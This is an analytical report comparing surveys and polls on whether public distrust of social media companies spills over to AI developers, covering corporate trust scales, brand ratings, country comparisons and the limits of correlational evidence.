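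In Pew's February 2026 survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, compared with 59% who had little or no confidence in the companies, according to The Next Web. People who think the government failed to control Facebook may want it to act sooner on AI, or they may conclude that it can't regulate it effectively.

State lawmakers have passed chatbot laws anyway. *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), published by Virginia's legislative staff, counts about 100 chatbot bills nationwide in 2026, 16 of which became law. It links the bills to rising use and to reports of delusions, emotional dependence and suicide, especially after long periods of use. A California law from October 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. An earlier draft would also have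 required operators to prevent their chatbots from using unpredictable rewards to encourage use, a technique critics often attribute to social media, but legislators removed that provision.

But demands for regulation don't always depend on the comparison with social media. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, told CNBC that it would be "tremendously misguided" to treat public hostility to AI as a public relations problem. She listed worries about the economy, jobs and people's sense of agency, all of which someone could share without having any complaint about Facebook.

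In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a case about how the companies had designed their services. Critics make similar arguments about the design of chatbots. *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, calls AI companions "unsafe and defective", especially for children. Chatbot companies may also find it harder than social media companies do to blame users for harmful content, because the chatbot writes its own replies.

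In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app De Freitas and colleagues later examined, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that the company had designed its chatbots to make children dependent on them. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died that April, made a similar allegation about ChatGPT in a lawsuit against OpenAI, which denied responsibility for his death. Character.AI agreed to settle Garcia's case in January 2026, so no jury ruled on her claim about its design.

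## Do people who distrust technology companies also distrust AI?

In surveys from Britain, Taiwan, Denmark, Australia and the United States, people who trusted companies less generally thought worse of AI or were less willing to use it. But the surveys measured trust in corporations in general, shops and other service firms, businesses that use AI, or AI developers. None measured trust in social media platforms, so they test only indirectly whether distrust of platforms spills over to AI.

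### Distrust of corporations in general

Schepman and Rodway (2022) surveyed 300 UK adults online in July 2021 for *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*. They measured distrust of corporations with 13 statements, such as "Corporations are driven by greed", and trust in other people with six, such as "Most people are trustworthy". Their AI questionnaire gives each person two scores, one for how much good they see in AI and one for how relaxed they are about its drawbacks.

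They then compared people of similar age, sex, education, computer skill and personality. People whose distrust of corporations was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely scores vary) scored 0.16 standard deviations lower on views of AI's benefits and 0.32 lower on being relaxed about its drawbacks. People who trusted others more saw more good in AI (0.16) but were not reliably more relaxed about its drawbacks (0.07). Together, the two kinds of trust explained about 5% of the variation in views of AI's benefits and 10% in views of its drawbacks, beyond what the other characteristics explained.

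Distrust of corporations therefore went with worry about AI's harms more than with doubts about its usefulness. You would expect this if people suspect companies' motives but not their competence. However, two of the eight statements about drawbacks were "Organisations use Artificial Intelligence unethically" and "Artificial Intelligence is used to spy on people". Anyone who thinks corporations are greedy will probably agree with both, whatever they think of the technology. Schepman and Rodway included these statements because large corporations often control AI. Including them makes sense in a questionnaire about AI, but it inflates the link with corporate distrust. The smaller figure, 0.16, probably better shows how far distrust of corporations extends to AI itself.

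As Schepman and Rodway note, Chen and Wen (2021) found a similar link in Taiwan, where they surveyed 1,009 people in spring 2019. Trust in AI was 0.15 higher when trust in corporations was one standard deviation higher, and 0.29 higher when trust in government was one standard deviation higher. The result looks more like general trust in institutions, because trust in corporations should have had the stronger link if people judged AI mainly by the companies that profit from it.

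Chen and Wen's measure of trust in AI is closer to a measure of trust in scientists. All three statements behind the score were about "the AI science community", including one that it could be trusted to do what is right. The sample also limits what the survey can show about distrust of platforms. Participants were 28 on average, and most came from a student forum or from Facebook, so the survey would have missed many people who distrusted Facebook enough to leave it.

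### Would people accept AI from a company they trust?

Asking about particular companies better reflects how people encounter AI in practice. Frank, Jacobsen and colleagues surveyed 503 Danish adults in March 2021 for *In companies we trust*. Each participant rated up to four companies they had recently used, from a list of 23 that covered groceries, mobile networks, delivery, online shopping, furniture and streaming, but not social media.

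For each company, participants rated their trust in it and then considered two imaginary AI services, one that would make personalised recommendations and one that would make decisions for the customer, such as renewing a subscription or ordering goods. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their likelihood of using the recommendation service at 3.78 on average, and the decision service at 2.71.

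People were more willing to use AI from companies they trusted. When trust was one standard deviation higher (about 1.4 points on a seven-point scale), willingness was 0.39 points higher on average. The published results imply a difference of about 0.53 points for the service that made recommendations and 0.25 for the one that made decisions.

Trust mattered less for the service that made decisions, which is odd because letting a company's AI spend your money would seem to require more trust in the company. Frank and colleagues think customers see such a service as a poor fit for the companies they know. In a separate test, they asked 81 people how well each service fitted the company they trusted most. The recommending service scored 5.04 out of 7 and the deciding one 3.38. It may also be that so few people wanted AI to make their decisions that distrust couldn't push their answers much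 lower.

Willingness to use AI varied a lot from person to person, but barely from company to company once the researchers had accounted for trust. Trust alone explained about 4% of the variation. The survey is better evidence about trust than about distrust, because people rated only companies they used, and average trust was 5.05 out of 7.

Still, this design could provide a strong test of spillover. Suppose a woman would accept AI from the supermarket she trusts but not from the phone company she distrusts. General distrust can't explain the difference, because hers is the same in both cases. Frank and colleagues' coefficient blends comparisons like this with comparisons between different people, so it doesn't isolate the effect of trust in a company. A researcher could separate the two kinds of comparison and add Facebook and TikTok to the companies studied.

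### Trust in companies that use or develop AI

Tam, Kim and Gong (2025), in *Support for Businesses' Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 420 Australian adults in September 2024. They separately measured trust and distrust of businesses that use AI. Trust strongly predicted how much benefit people saw in AI products (0.72), while distrust hardly did (−0.08).

The second figure shows only what distrust adds once the model has accounted for trust, and the two overlap, so it counts less against the idea that distrust spreads to AI than it first appears to. Tam and colleagues asked about AI's benefits, such as convenience and productivity, but not about its harms. In Britain, distrust of corporations was associated mainly with concern about harms. An Australian who thinks businesses use AI "in a deceptive and fraudulent way" may still agree that AI saves time.

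The high figure for trust is also hard to interpret, because the questions about businesses were partly about AI. One statement was "Businesses are responsible and reliable in their use of AI". Someone impressed by AI is likely to agree with that and to see benefits in AI products, even if their opinion of business affects neither answer.

The best data on AI developers come from a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023, which Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues analysed in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025). They measured trust in AI companies with three questions, including whether companies such as OpenAI, which create the large language models behind chatbots, put safety over profits. They measured trust in AI itself with statements about chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI. The two scores correlated at 0.67, which is high for opinions of different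 things.

People who trusted the companies more also saw less risk from AI (−0.39) and supported slowing its development less (−0.41). Among people with similar trust in government and in AI, Bullock and colleagues found that those who trusted the companies more still showed less support for slowing AI down (−0.27) and for banning its most advanced forms (−0.11). So two people can trust AI equally but disagree about regulating it because one trusts the companies more.

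When the researchers also adjusted for perceived risk, the link with support for slowing AI down shrank to −0.14 and the link with support for bans disappeared. Distrust of developers may make AI seem more dangerous, which then makes people want to ban it, but the figures would also fit if people who already think AI is dangerous come to distrust the firms that build it.

The link between trust in government and support for slowing AI down depended on the adjustments. Before them, people who trusted governments more were less supportive (−0.28), much like people who trusted the companies. After them, people who trusted governments more seemed to be more supportive (0.23), the opposite of the pattern for trust in companies. The adjusted result might suggest that general distrust doesn't fully explain support for slowing AI down, since it should link both kinds of trust to that support in the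 same direction.

Palm and colleagues describe two studies in which other American researchers asked about technology companies specifically. In the first, by David and colleagues (2024), people with more trust in technology corporations preferred to let companies regulate themselves. In the second, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked whether scientists and technology companies would develop AI responsibly. The link that Palm and colleagues report from this second study is between support for AI and trust in the scientists.

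The table sets out what the five main surveys compared.

| Survey | Whom people trusted or distrusted | Opinion of AI | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schepman and Rodway | Corporations in general | AI's benefits; its drawbacks | −0.16; −0.32 |
| Chen and Wen | Corporations in general | Trust in AI scientists | 0.15 |
| Frank and colleagues | 23 service companies | Willingness to use the company's AI | 0.39 points out of 7 |
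| Tam and colleagues | Businesses that use AI | Benefits of AI products | 0.72 for trust; −0.08 for distrust |
| Bullock and colleagues | AI developers | Trust in AI systems | 0.67 |

The numbers aren't strictly comparable, partly because the American one is a plain correlation and the others adjust for different sets of characteristics. Still, the strongest links come from surveys whose questions about companies already mentioned AI, so questions that don't mention it, such as ones about Facebook's conduct on social media, might show a much weaker link.

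### How much of the link is general distrust?

Part of any correlation between distrust of companies and distrust of AI may come from general distrust, and analysts can estimate what is left after removing it. Suppose the two distrusts correlate at 0.50, and each correlates at 0.60 with general distrust. If general distrust were the only connection between them, they would correlate at 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. That leaves 0.14 to explain. Dividing by the share of variation that general distrust doesn't account for gives the partial correlation:

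(0.50 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.22.

Two scores with a correlation of 0.50 share 25% of their variation, while two with a correlation of 0.22 share about 5%. General distrust would therefore account for most of the apparent connection in this example.

The answer depends heavily on how well the survey measures general distrust. If half the variation in the general distrust score were noise, its correlations with the other two scores would fall from 0.60 to about 0.42, and the same calculation would give a partial correlation of 0.39 instead of 0.22.

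The correlations that Bullock and colleagues published allow a similar calculation with real data, using trust in governments as a rough stand-in for general trust. It correlated at 0.68 with trust in AI companies and at 0.62 with trust in AI. Because these two figures differ, the calculation needs the general formula:

(0.67 − 0.68 × 0.62) / √((1 − 0.68²) × (1 − 0.62²)) ≈ 0.43.

Adjusting for general trust, measured by a single question about governments, lowers the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43 and the shared variation from about 45% to 19%. A good part of the link remains, but the estimate could be wrong in either direction. One question is a crude measure of general trust, so the adjustment probably removes too little. But the question asked about governments as one of the "parts" of AI systems, so it also partly measures opinion of AI and may remove too much.

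Schepman and Rodway's result also leaves open whether a general distrust of institutions explains both distrust of corporations and distrust of AI. They adjusted for trust in other people, but their British survey did not measure trust in institutions. Someone can trust their neighbours and still distrust banks, newspapers and government departments.

There is good evidence that trust in institutions outside the technology industry predicts opinion of AI. Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026), in *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries in three rounds. People with consistently higher political trust were more positive and less negative about AI, and trust in the European Union (EU) was an especially strong predictor. The EU doesn't make chatbots, so this fits well with the idea that some people are distrustful in general. But the EU does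 regulate AI, and people who trust it may feel safer for that reason. Political trust would then be a cause of their opinion of AI, not just a sign of a trusting temperament.

### Similar questions, similar answers

People's habits in answering surveys can also create correlations. Some agree with most statements, some avoid the ends of a scale, and some tick the same box all the way down the page. If such habits account for a quarter of the variation in each of two scores, the scores will correlate at 0.25 even if the underlying opinions are unrelated.

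Chen and Wen's survey was especially prone to this problem because it used nearly identical statements for corporations, government and AI scientists, including one saying that the respondent trusted each "to do what is right". A person answering quickly may give much the same answer each time.

Tam and colleagues removed people who gave the same answer throughout, but less extreme answering habits are harder to detect. Average agreement with their statements about trust was 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. If people had treated distrust as the exact opposite of trust, average agreement with the statements about distrust would have been 2.8, but it was 3.3. Some Australians may really have both trusted and distrusted businesses, or they may have tended to agree with whatever they read.

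Bullock and colleagues checked whether a single underlying factor could explain most of the variation in their data. It explained 37%, below the usual warning level of 50%, though they acknowledge that the check isn't definitive. The test is weak because answering habits could noticeably inflate every correlation in a survey while explaining far less than half the variation. It would be better to ask about companies and AI a few weeks apart, and to word half the statements so that agreement signals distrust.

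### Can opinion of AI change opinion of companies?

Distrust could also spread from AI to companies, the reverse of the spillover claim. A translator who fears that AI will take her job may come to resent OpenAI for making it, even if she never minded Facebook. Her survey answers would contribute to the same correlation between distrust of companies and distrust of AI. Statistical models of a single survey can't show which attitude causes the other, because the analyst chooses which one to use as the predictor. Tam and colleagues used trust in businesses to predict opinion of AI, while researchers in a twelve-country study used attitudes toward AI to predict trust in major technology companies.

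Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, tested the reverse: whether an institution's use of AI affects trust in it. Between July 2020 and April 2021, they collected 18,758 answers to one-question online surveys. Some respondents rated how far they trusted the people in charge of American companies to do what is best for society. Others rated those in charge of American companies "that use Artificial Intelligence systems". The researchers made the same comparison for police precincts, hospitals and government agencies. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

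| Institution | No mention of AI | Institution uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 |

Mentioning AI lowered trust in the police, hospitals and companies, but slightly raised trust in government agencies. Collins and Jones suggest that Americans may trust the government even less than they trust AI. This fits the averages, which are closer together when the question mentions AI. People may have blended their opinions of the institution and of AI, which would lower trust in the more trusted institutions and raise it in the least trusted one.

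Only part of the drop for companies was specific to AI. Mentioning an ordinary technology, smartphone apps, lowered trust about half as much as mentioning AI did, to 3.53. Companies that gave their workers implicit bias training, which is meant to reduce unconscious prejudice, scored 3.29, slightly below those that used AI. Mindfulness training made no reliable difference.

The result for companies could also fit the usual account of spillover, in which distrust passes from companies to AI. In 2020, trust may have fallen because the phrase "American companies that use Artificial Intelligence systems" made people think of Google and Facebook, which they already distrusted, instead of, say, a carmaker. That can't explain the drop for hospitals, however. The experiment shows that linking an institution with AI can lower trust in it, so some of the correlation in ordinary surveys may come from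 opinion of AI affecting opinion of companies. It doesn't show how much, or whether distrust also passes from companies to AI.

### Following the same people over time

Most research in this field can't separate cause from effect. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes toward AI. Nearly 60% of the studies relied on surveys, and 12.4% used survey experiments. The review grouped the studies by topics such as healthcare, policing and education, with no separate group for social media.

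Panel studies can help with the question of direction. One common method, the cross-lagged panel model, works as follows:

1. Researchers measure distrust of companies and distrust of AI in the same people at two or more times.
2. Among people who distrusted AI equally at the start, they check whether those who distrusted companies more came to distrust AI more later.
3. Among people who distrusted companies equally at the start, they check whether those who distrusted AI more came to distrust companies more later.
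4. They compare the two results. If only the check in step 2 finds a link, distrust more likely spread from companies to AI.

Even this wouldn't prove that distrust of technology companies causes distrust of AI. If a newspaper campaign against the whole industry turned people against Facebook in the spring and against chatbots in the autumn, distrust of Facebook would predict later distrust of AI without causing it.

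In *Testing a dynamic model of trust in AI*, Yamamoto, Xu and colleagues used three rounds of interviews with US employees and a cross-lagged model to study how trust in AI develops and how it affects critical thinking. Their study doesn't address whether distrust of technology companies comes before distrust of AI.

In their panel study, Koivula and colleagues separate lasting differences between people from changes in the same person over time. The link they found with political trust comes from the lasting differences, which a general tendency to distrust can easily produce. A stronger sign of spillover would be that people became more negative about AI after their own trust in platforms fell.

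News coverage may also cause distrust of companies and AI to rise together. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* reports a Dutch survey that tracked opinions of ChatGPT over time and found that the news coverage people had seen did not influence what they thought of ChatGPT's impact on society. This is some evidence against the idea that journalists spread alarm about AI, though the survey covered only one country and one chatbot.

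The panel that Brookings described measures attitudes toward platforms more directly. Its researchers asked the same Americans in 2018 and 2021 about their confidence in particular technology companies, but the second round ended before ChatGPT came out. Adding questions about AI to a panel like that would show whether people who distrusted Facebook at the start later became more negative about AI.

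## Does the public judge AI developers apart from social media companies?

If distrust of AI comes from distrust of social media platforms, it should fall mainly on AI developers that also run social networks, such as Meta and X, and less on OpenAI or Anthropic. Ratings of named companies can test this. Google and Microsoft are harder to classify because they own YouTube and LinkedIn, respectively, but most people know them for other products.

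### Company reputations before and after ChatGPT

The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of well-known companies in the United States every year. The Harris Poll first asks about 6,000 Americans which companies have the best and worst reputations, then has a larger sample rate the 100 most visible ones (Axios, 2026). People rate only companies they know, on qualities such as trust and character, and Harris combines the ratings into a score out of 100.

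Social media companies already had poor reputations before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots can't have been the cause. In the reputation ranking in Axios' *Tech firms' big trust gap* (2022), TikTok came 94th, Facebook 97th and Twitter 98th, while Samsung came 6th, Microsoft 15th and Google 31st.

The 2024 scores followed the same pattern. Most of the scores below come from Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI*, and Reddit's comes from Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024).

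| Company | Best known for | Score in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | 81.2 |
| Alphabet | Google | 77.6 |
| Microsoft | Software | 77.5 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | 71.8 |
| Reddit | Social media | 65 |
| ByteDance | TikTok | 60.7 |
| Meta | Facebook and Instagram | 59.6 |
| X | Social media | 58.8 |

The four social media companies averaged 61 and the other four averaged 77. But these scores can't establish that people don't trust social media companies "with AI", as the headline puts it, because Harris asked about each company as a whole. Meta's low score may only mean that people dislike Facebook. It doesn't show whether they would think worse of a chatbot because Meta made it. A reputation score also covers much more than trust. In 2022, Apple ranked fifth for its products and services but 54th for trust.

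The gap seems to have lasted. X scored poorly again in 2025 (Axios, 2025). *Which companies have the best and worst reputations, according to Americans?* (Giles, 2026) reported "very good" scores for Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, and less favourable views of TikTok, X and Meta. Harris revised its formula in 2026, dropping innovation and growth and adding relevance, but this moved scores by only 0.1 points on average.

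However, AI developers with no social network ranked far apart. Axios (2026) ranked Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th, the same place OpenAI had held in 2024. Neither company has a social media past, so that can't explain the 53-place difference. Anthropic's conduct might explain some of it. Earlier in 2026, the company refused to lift safeguards that stop the US government from using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. That spring, the polling firm Slingshot Strategies had 1,087 Americans answer questions about AI aloud, and several praised Anthropic for this stance (*Americans on AI, in their own words*, 2026). Some people evidently judge an AI developer by its own actions.

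### Trust in named AI brands

Ratings of AI products address this question more directly. In June and July 2025, YouGov surveyed about 12,000 people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025). *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives American figures from the pollster Morning Consult for March and April 2026. The table shows the share who trusted and distrusted each brand, then the share who trusted it among those who expressed either view. The distrust figures for the six countries are each brand's trust score minus its net score, so rounding could shift them slightly.

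| Brand | Six countries, trust / distrust | Trust, among those who chose a side | US, trust / distrust | Trust, among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | 18% / 11% | 62% | 38% / 15% | 72% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 12% / 7% | 63% | 37% / 16% | 70% |
| Anthropic | – | – | 17% / 9% | 65% |
| ChatGPT (six countries) or OpenAI (US) | 29% / 17% | 63% | 32% / 23% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 12% / 16% | 43% | 38% / 30% | 56% |
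| DeepSeek | – | – | 16% / 16% | 50% |

In the six countries, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot had almost the same net score among people with an opinion, and Meta AI was about 20 points behind. The Reuters Institute found that 46% had heard of Meta AI and only 32% had heard of Copilot, so obscurity doesn't explain the gap. This is good evidence that the public judges AI developers apart from social media companies. But DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that has never run a social network, had the same net score as Meta AI (−4), so other factors can also lead to a poor rating. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had a net score near zero, but only 15% had heard of it.

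The American figures are much less clear. Meta AI trailed OpenAI by only two points among people who expressed either trust or distrust. Over the previous year, Meta AI had lost about five points of net trust (trust minus distrust) and OpenAI about two, so Meta AI was probably slightly ahead in 2025.

Part of the discrepancy may come from the names used in the questions. The Reuters Institute asked about ChatGPT, while the Morning Consult figures in the table are for OpenAI. Morning Consult tracks ChatGPT separately, and found net trust in the US of +18 for ChatGPT, +9 for OpenAI and +8 for Meta AI. Meta AI is therefore trusted much less than ChatGPT but about as much as OpenAI. Since Meta AI is a product, the fairer comparison is with ChatGPT, which favours the spillover claim. But it's unclear whether people who trust ChatGPT more than OpenAI think better of the product or just don't know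 who makes it.

Meta AI was also the only brand that most people who don't use AI had an opinion about. Laughlin attributes this to the prominence of Facebook and Meta, which seems the likely source of non-users' opinions. This supports the idea that opinions of a platform carry over to its AI, but those opinions aren't necessarily negative. Seventeen percent of Americans trusted Meta AI "a lot", the same share as for Gemini, though another 17% did not trust Meta AI at all, the highest share for any of these brands.

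Gemini had the highest trust in the American figures and was the only leading brand to gain much trust over the year, rising six points. This counts against the idea that people distrust AI because they distrust the advertising business, since Google sells more advertising than Meta, and YouTube and Meta lost the same court case over addictive design. Perhaps people don't think of Google as a social media company because YouTube has kept a largely separate identity. If so, Meta AI's association with Facebook hurts it, and people aren't working out which firms profit from their attention.

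Comparing trust in Microsoft's Copilot with trust in OpenAI is close to a natural experiment. For years Copilot ran mainly on OpenAI's models, so people were rating much the same technology under two names. Among Americans who said they either trusted or distrusted each one, 70% trusted Copilot and 58% trusted OpenAI. Copilot and ChatGPT have different features and users, so the gap can't be due to the name alone, but a good reputation from older products may carry over to AI much as a bad one does.

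### Do people know who makes which AI?

People can hold a company's past against its AI only if they know that the company made it. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters in March 2026 which companies they had heard of, for *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* At least 92% had heard of Meta, while 74% had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI. Only 1.8% claimed to know Moros, a company the researchers had made up, which suggests that few people ticked names at random.

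Products and their makers can differ greatly in fame. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 51% of adults had heard of Grok, more than three times the share of voters who had heard of xAI. Poll questions about "xAI" and "Grok" therefore draw opinions from quite different groups of people. Most of Slingshot's respondents had little to say about particular AI companies because they couldn't tell them apart.

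People who know of a less famous company aren't typical of the public. Awareness of Anthropic was 20 points higher among Democrats than Republicans, and 26 points higher among voters with a postgraduate degree than among those with no more than a high school education. Anthropic's good ratings come from the roughly one quarter of Americans who had an opinion of it, 65% of whom trusted it. If everyone else learned about Anthropic and 58% of them trusted it, the same share that now trusts OpenAI among people with an opinion of it, Anthropic's overall figure would fall to about 60%, and most of its lead over OpenAI would disappear.

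The same problem affects *Few People Trust AI*, a September 2025 survey of 1,177 Americans by the reputation consultancy Caliber. Meta scored lowest for trust and liking, at 61 out of 100, and Cohere, a developer that sells mainly to businesses, scored highest, at 81. Caliber concludes that people trust smaller companies more. But if 5% of the sample knew Cohere, its score would come from about 60 people, many of whom probably worked with AI.

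It is hard to tell how much of the distrust of xAI, the maker of Grok, comes from Musk's ownership of the social media platform X. Among Americans aware of xAI, 37% distrusted it, making it the fifth most distrusted of the 3,198 brands that Morning Consult tracks. Slingshot found that people's opinions of Grok mostly followed their opinions of Musk. Grok had also produced sexualised images of women and children, which gave people a reason to distrust it whatever they thought of X.

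Ratings of chief executives don't support the idea that the public judges AI developers apart from social media companies, either. In a survey reported in The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), more young Americans distrusted Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI than distrusted Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, although many had probably never heard of Amodei.

### AI companies and the technology sector

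People in the US and the UK rank technology companies near the top of all industries for fulfilling their responsibilities to society, but they rank AI companies much lower. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI inherits its reputation from the technology sector as a whole. The rankings come from GlobeScan's *Why AI Companies Face Uneven Societal Trust across Markets*, which is based on an online survey of over 30,000 people in 33 markets. Respondents rated 21 types of company, from farming to oil, against one another.

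Technology companies were among the top five in the US, the UK, Germany, India and the Netherlands. Australians and Canadians also rated them far above AI companies, while in China the two ranked close together. People don't seem to simply extend their opinion of the technology sector to AI everywhere. Americans and Britons apparently approve of technology companies but have doubts about AI companies.

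GlobeScan's result doesn't rule out that distrust of social media companies has carried over to AI companies. The survey used the category "Technology/computer companies", which may have made respondents think of Apple, Samsung or the maker of their laptop. None of its 21 categories was social media, and Pew has found Americans far more positive about technology companies than about social media. Someone who admires computer makers, despises Facebook and sees OpenAI as another Facebook would give answers that fit GlobeScan's pattern. Adding a social media category would help test this. If AI companies ranked low mainly in countries where social media companies did too, it would look more likely that the distrust had carried over.

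Rankings also don't show how much people approve of an industry, which can come near the top because people think even less of the others. *Key finding* (Ludwig 2026), published by Pew in December 2026, reported that few US adults trust the heads of technology companies to serve the public. This doesn't contradict GlobeScan, but it makes the high ranking weaker evidence that people like the industry.

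Morning Consult included social media when it asked 1,048 Americans in May 2026 whom they trusted to use AI responsibly. Net trust was −14 for AI companies, −18 for large tech companies and −23 for social media platforms. Large tech companies scored slightly below AI companies, the reverse of GlobeScan's order. The four-point gap could be chance, but the word "large" may also have made people think of Google and Meta instead of computer makers.

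Social media platforms scored nine points lower than AI companies, as expected if the public judges each kind of company on its own record. Unlike the Axios Harris ratings, the question was about AI. But news organisations scored −22 and the federal government −28, and neither has a history of running social networks. General distrust could therefore explain most of the platforms' low score, and their own history only a little of it.

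People who know the brands distrust AI and social media about equally. Across the AI brands that Morning Consult tracks, an average of 25.5% of those aware of a brand distrusted it, compared with 25.4% for social media brands. The averages were slightly higher for hard seltzers (25.8%) and waxing (26.9%), so the similarity between AI and social media is weak evidence of a shared cause.

In April 2026, a customer survey produced another apparent tie between AI platforms and social media. ACSI's *As AI Use Grows, Americans Worry About Losing Human Interaction* (2026) gave AI platforms 73 out of 100, and CNET's Pendlebury, covering the survey, reported a score of 74 for social media. Forrest Morgeson, a marketing professor who works with ACSI, was unusually direct about the spillover claim. He said that people had learned to distrust social media companies with their data and that AI's privacy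 scores suggested "they're carrying that skepticism forward".

These scores measure customer satisfaction, although Pendlebury called Gemini, which scored highest among AI platforms at 76, the most trusted. Satisfaction is a poor guide to trust, since TikTok scored 77, four points above ChatGPT and Claude, even though its owner has one of the worst reputations in the Axios Harris ranking. Low privacy scores for AI wouldn't prove Morgeson's claim either, because people tell chatbots about their health and finances and may worry about that regardless of what Facebook did.

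### Experiments that change the company

An experiment can separate a company's reputation from the quality of its products, which polls can't do, by describing the same product as the work of different companies. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) reports such an experiment with invented companies. In February 2024, 600 people in Singapore each graded 40 short descriptions of AI companies. The first 13 were for practice, which left 16,200 grades to analyse. Each description combined five traits, each with three versions. The table shows how much each trait's two better versions raised the average grade compared with the worst.

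| Trait | Worst version | Middle version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explains nothing about how its AI works | Explains some of it (+0.87) | Explains it fully (+1.82) |
| Benevolence | Doesn't envision benefits for society and ignores customers' feedback | Envisions benefits but ignores feedback (+0.69) | Envisions benefits and uses feedback (+1.52) |
| Standards | Follows its own | Follows national ones (+0.47) | Follows international ones (+0.62) |
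| Training data | Small amount, from public sources | Large amount, from public sources (+0.43) | Small amount, designed for the task (+0.02) |
| Reliability | Works in standard settings | Also works in some complex settings (+0.12) | Also works in many complex settings (+0.14) |

Under the researchers' model, a company with the worst version of every attribute would get a grade of about 2.9, and one with the highest-scoring versions would get about 7.4. Transparency and benevolence account for roughly three-quarters of that difference, and platform companies have their worst reputations in these two areas. People who assume that Meta hides how its AI works and ignores its users could therefore give it a low grade without doubting that the AI works.

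Reliability had a small effect, but people may still care whether AI works. Even the worst version of the technology could do its job in ordinary settings, and reliability might have mattered a great deal if some companies' products had failed at everyday tasks. The participants came from Telegram groups for people who take part in experiments, and probably included a higher share of students than the general population. They also read dozens of bare lists of traits one after another, so they may have paid more attention to small differences than they would in ordinary life. When Caliber asked Americans directly whether they were more likely to trust a company that was open about its use of AI, 25% agreed and 31% disagreed.

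Invented companies also have no past, so the experiment can't show how much a record in social media reduces trust in a real one. Researchers could test whether the same openness earns Meta and OpenAI the same trust by putting Meta's name on some descriptions and OpenAI's on others. It might not. Meta let people download its Llama models from 2023 on, which revealed more about its technology than OpenAI did about the models behind ChatGPT. People in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey still trusted ChatGPT more than Meta AI, though most of them had probably never heard of Llama.

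## Why do some countries trust both technology companies and AI more than others?

ChatGPT is much the same product everywhere, but trust in it varies widely by country. In spring 2026 its net trust (trust minus distrust) ranged from +80 in Nigeria to +3 in Canada, according to the 28-country tracking that Laughlin reports. Spillover could help explain this gap if Canadians hold Facebook's record against ChatGPT and Nigerians don't. In that case, countries that distrust social media companies should also distrust AI. A twelve-country study suggests that they do, but the two kinds of distrust could go together for several other reasons.

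### The pattern across countries

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covered 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America tended to be more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America tended to be more nervous. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) found a similar divide. People in emerging economies reported more trust in AI and more use of it than people in advanced economies, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*.

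Most of these surveys include few questions about the companies behind AI. The Ipsos series in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a question about whether companies that use AI will protect personal data, but none about AI developers in particular. In 2026 Ipsos also asked about advertising, which makes AI more like social media. Across the 32 countries, 46% said they would trust an AI tool less if advertisers influenced its answers, and in 15 countries a majority said so. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries how concerned or excited they were about AI, and whether they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate it.

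The Trust Barometer, a yearly survey by the public relations firm Edelman, comes closest to providing the data needed to test for spillover, because it rates technology companies, AI companies and social media separately. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reported that trust in technology companies was about 30 percentage points higher in China than in the United States, and that the gap was even wider for AI companies. GlobeScan's rankings also placed technology and AI companies close together in China but far apart in the United States. Worldwide, social media was the least trusted industry, but it was the only one in which trust rose over the year. Trust in technology companies fell by three points.

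Despite that fall, net trust in ChatGPT rose between April 2025 and April 2026 in 12 of the 15 countries for which Laughlin gives a change. It fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia. The two surveys cover different countries and slightly different periods, so this is only weak evidence that trust in AI can rise while trust in the industry falls.

The table compares seven large countries. The first two columns come from Edelman's *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026), an online survey of about 1,200 people in each of 28 countries in autumn 2025. "Trust in institutions" is the average share of respondents who trusted business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations. The last column comes from Laughlin, who has no figure for China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT.

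| Country | Trust in institutions | Think the next generation will be better off | Net trust in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 80% | 56% | – |
| India | 74% | 53% | +72.5 |
| Brazil | 56% | 30% | +55.5 |
| United States | 47% | 21% | +18.0 |
| Germany | 44% | 8% | +21.8 |
| UK | 44% | 14% | +11.2 |
| Japan | 38% | 14% | +21.0 |

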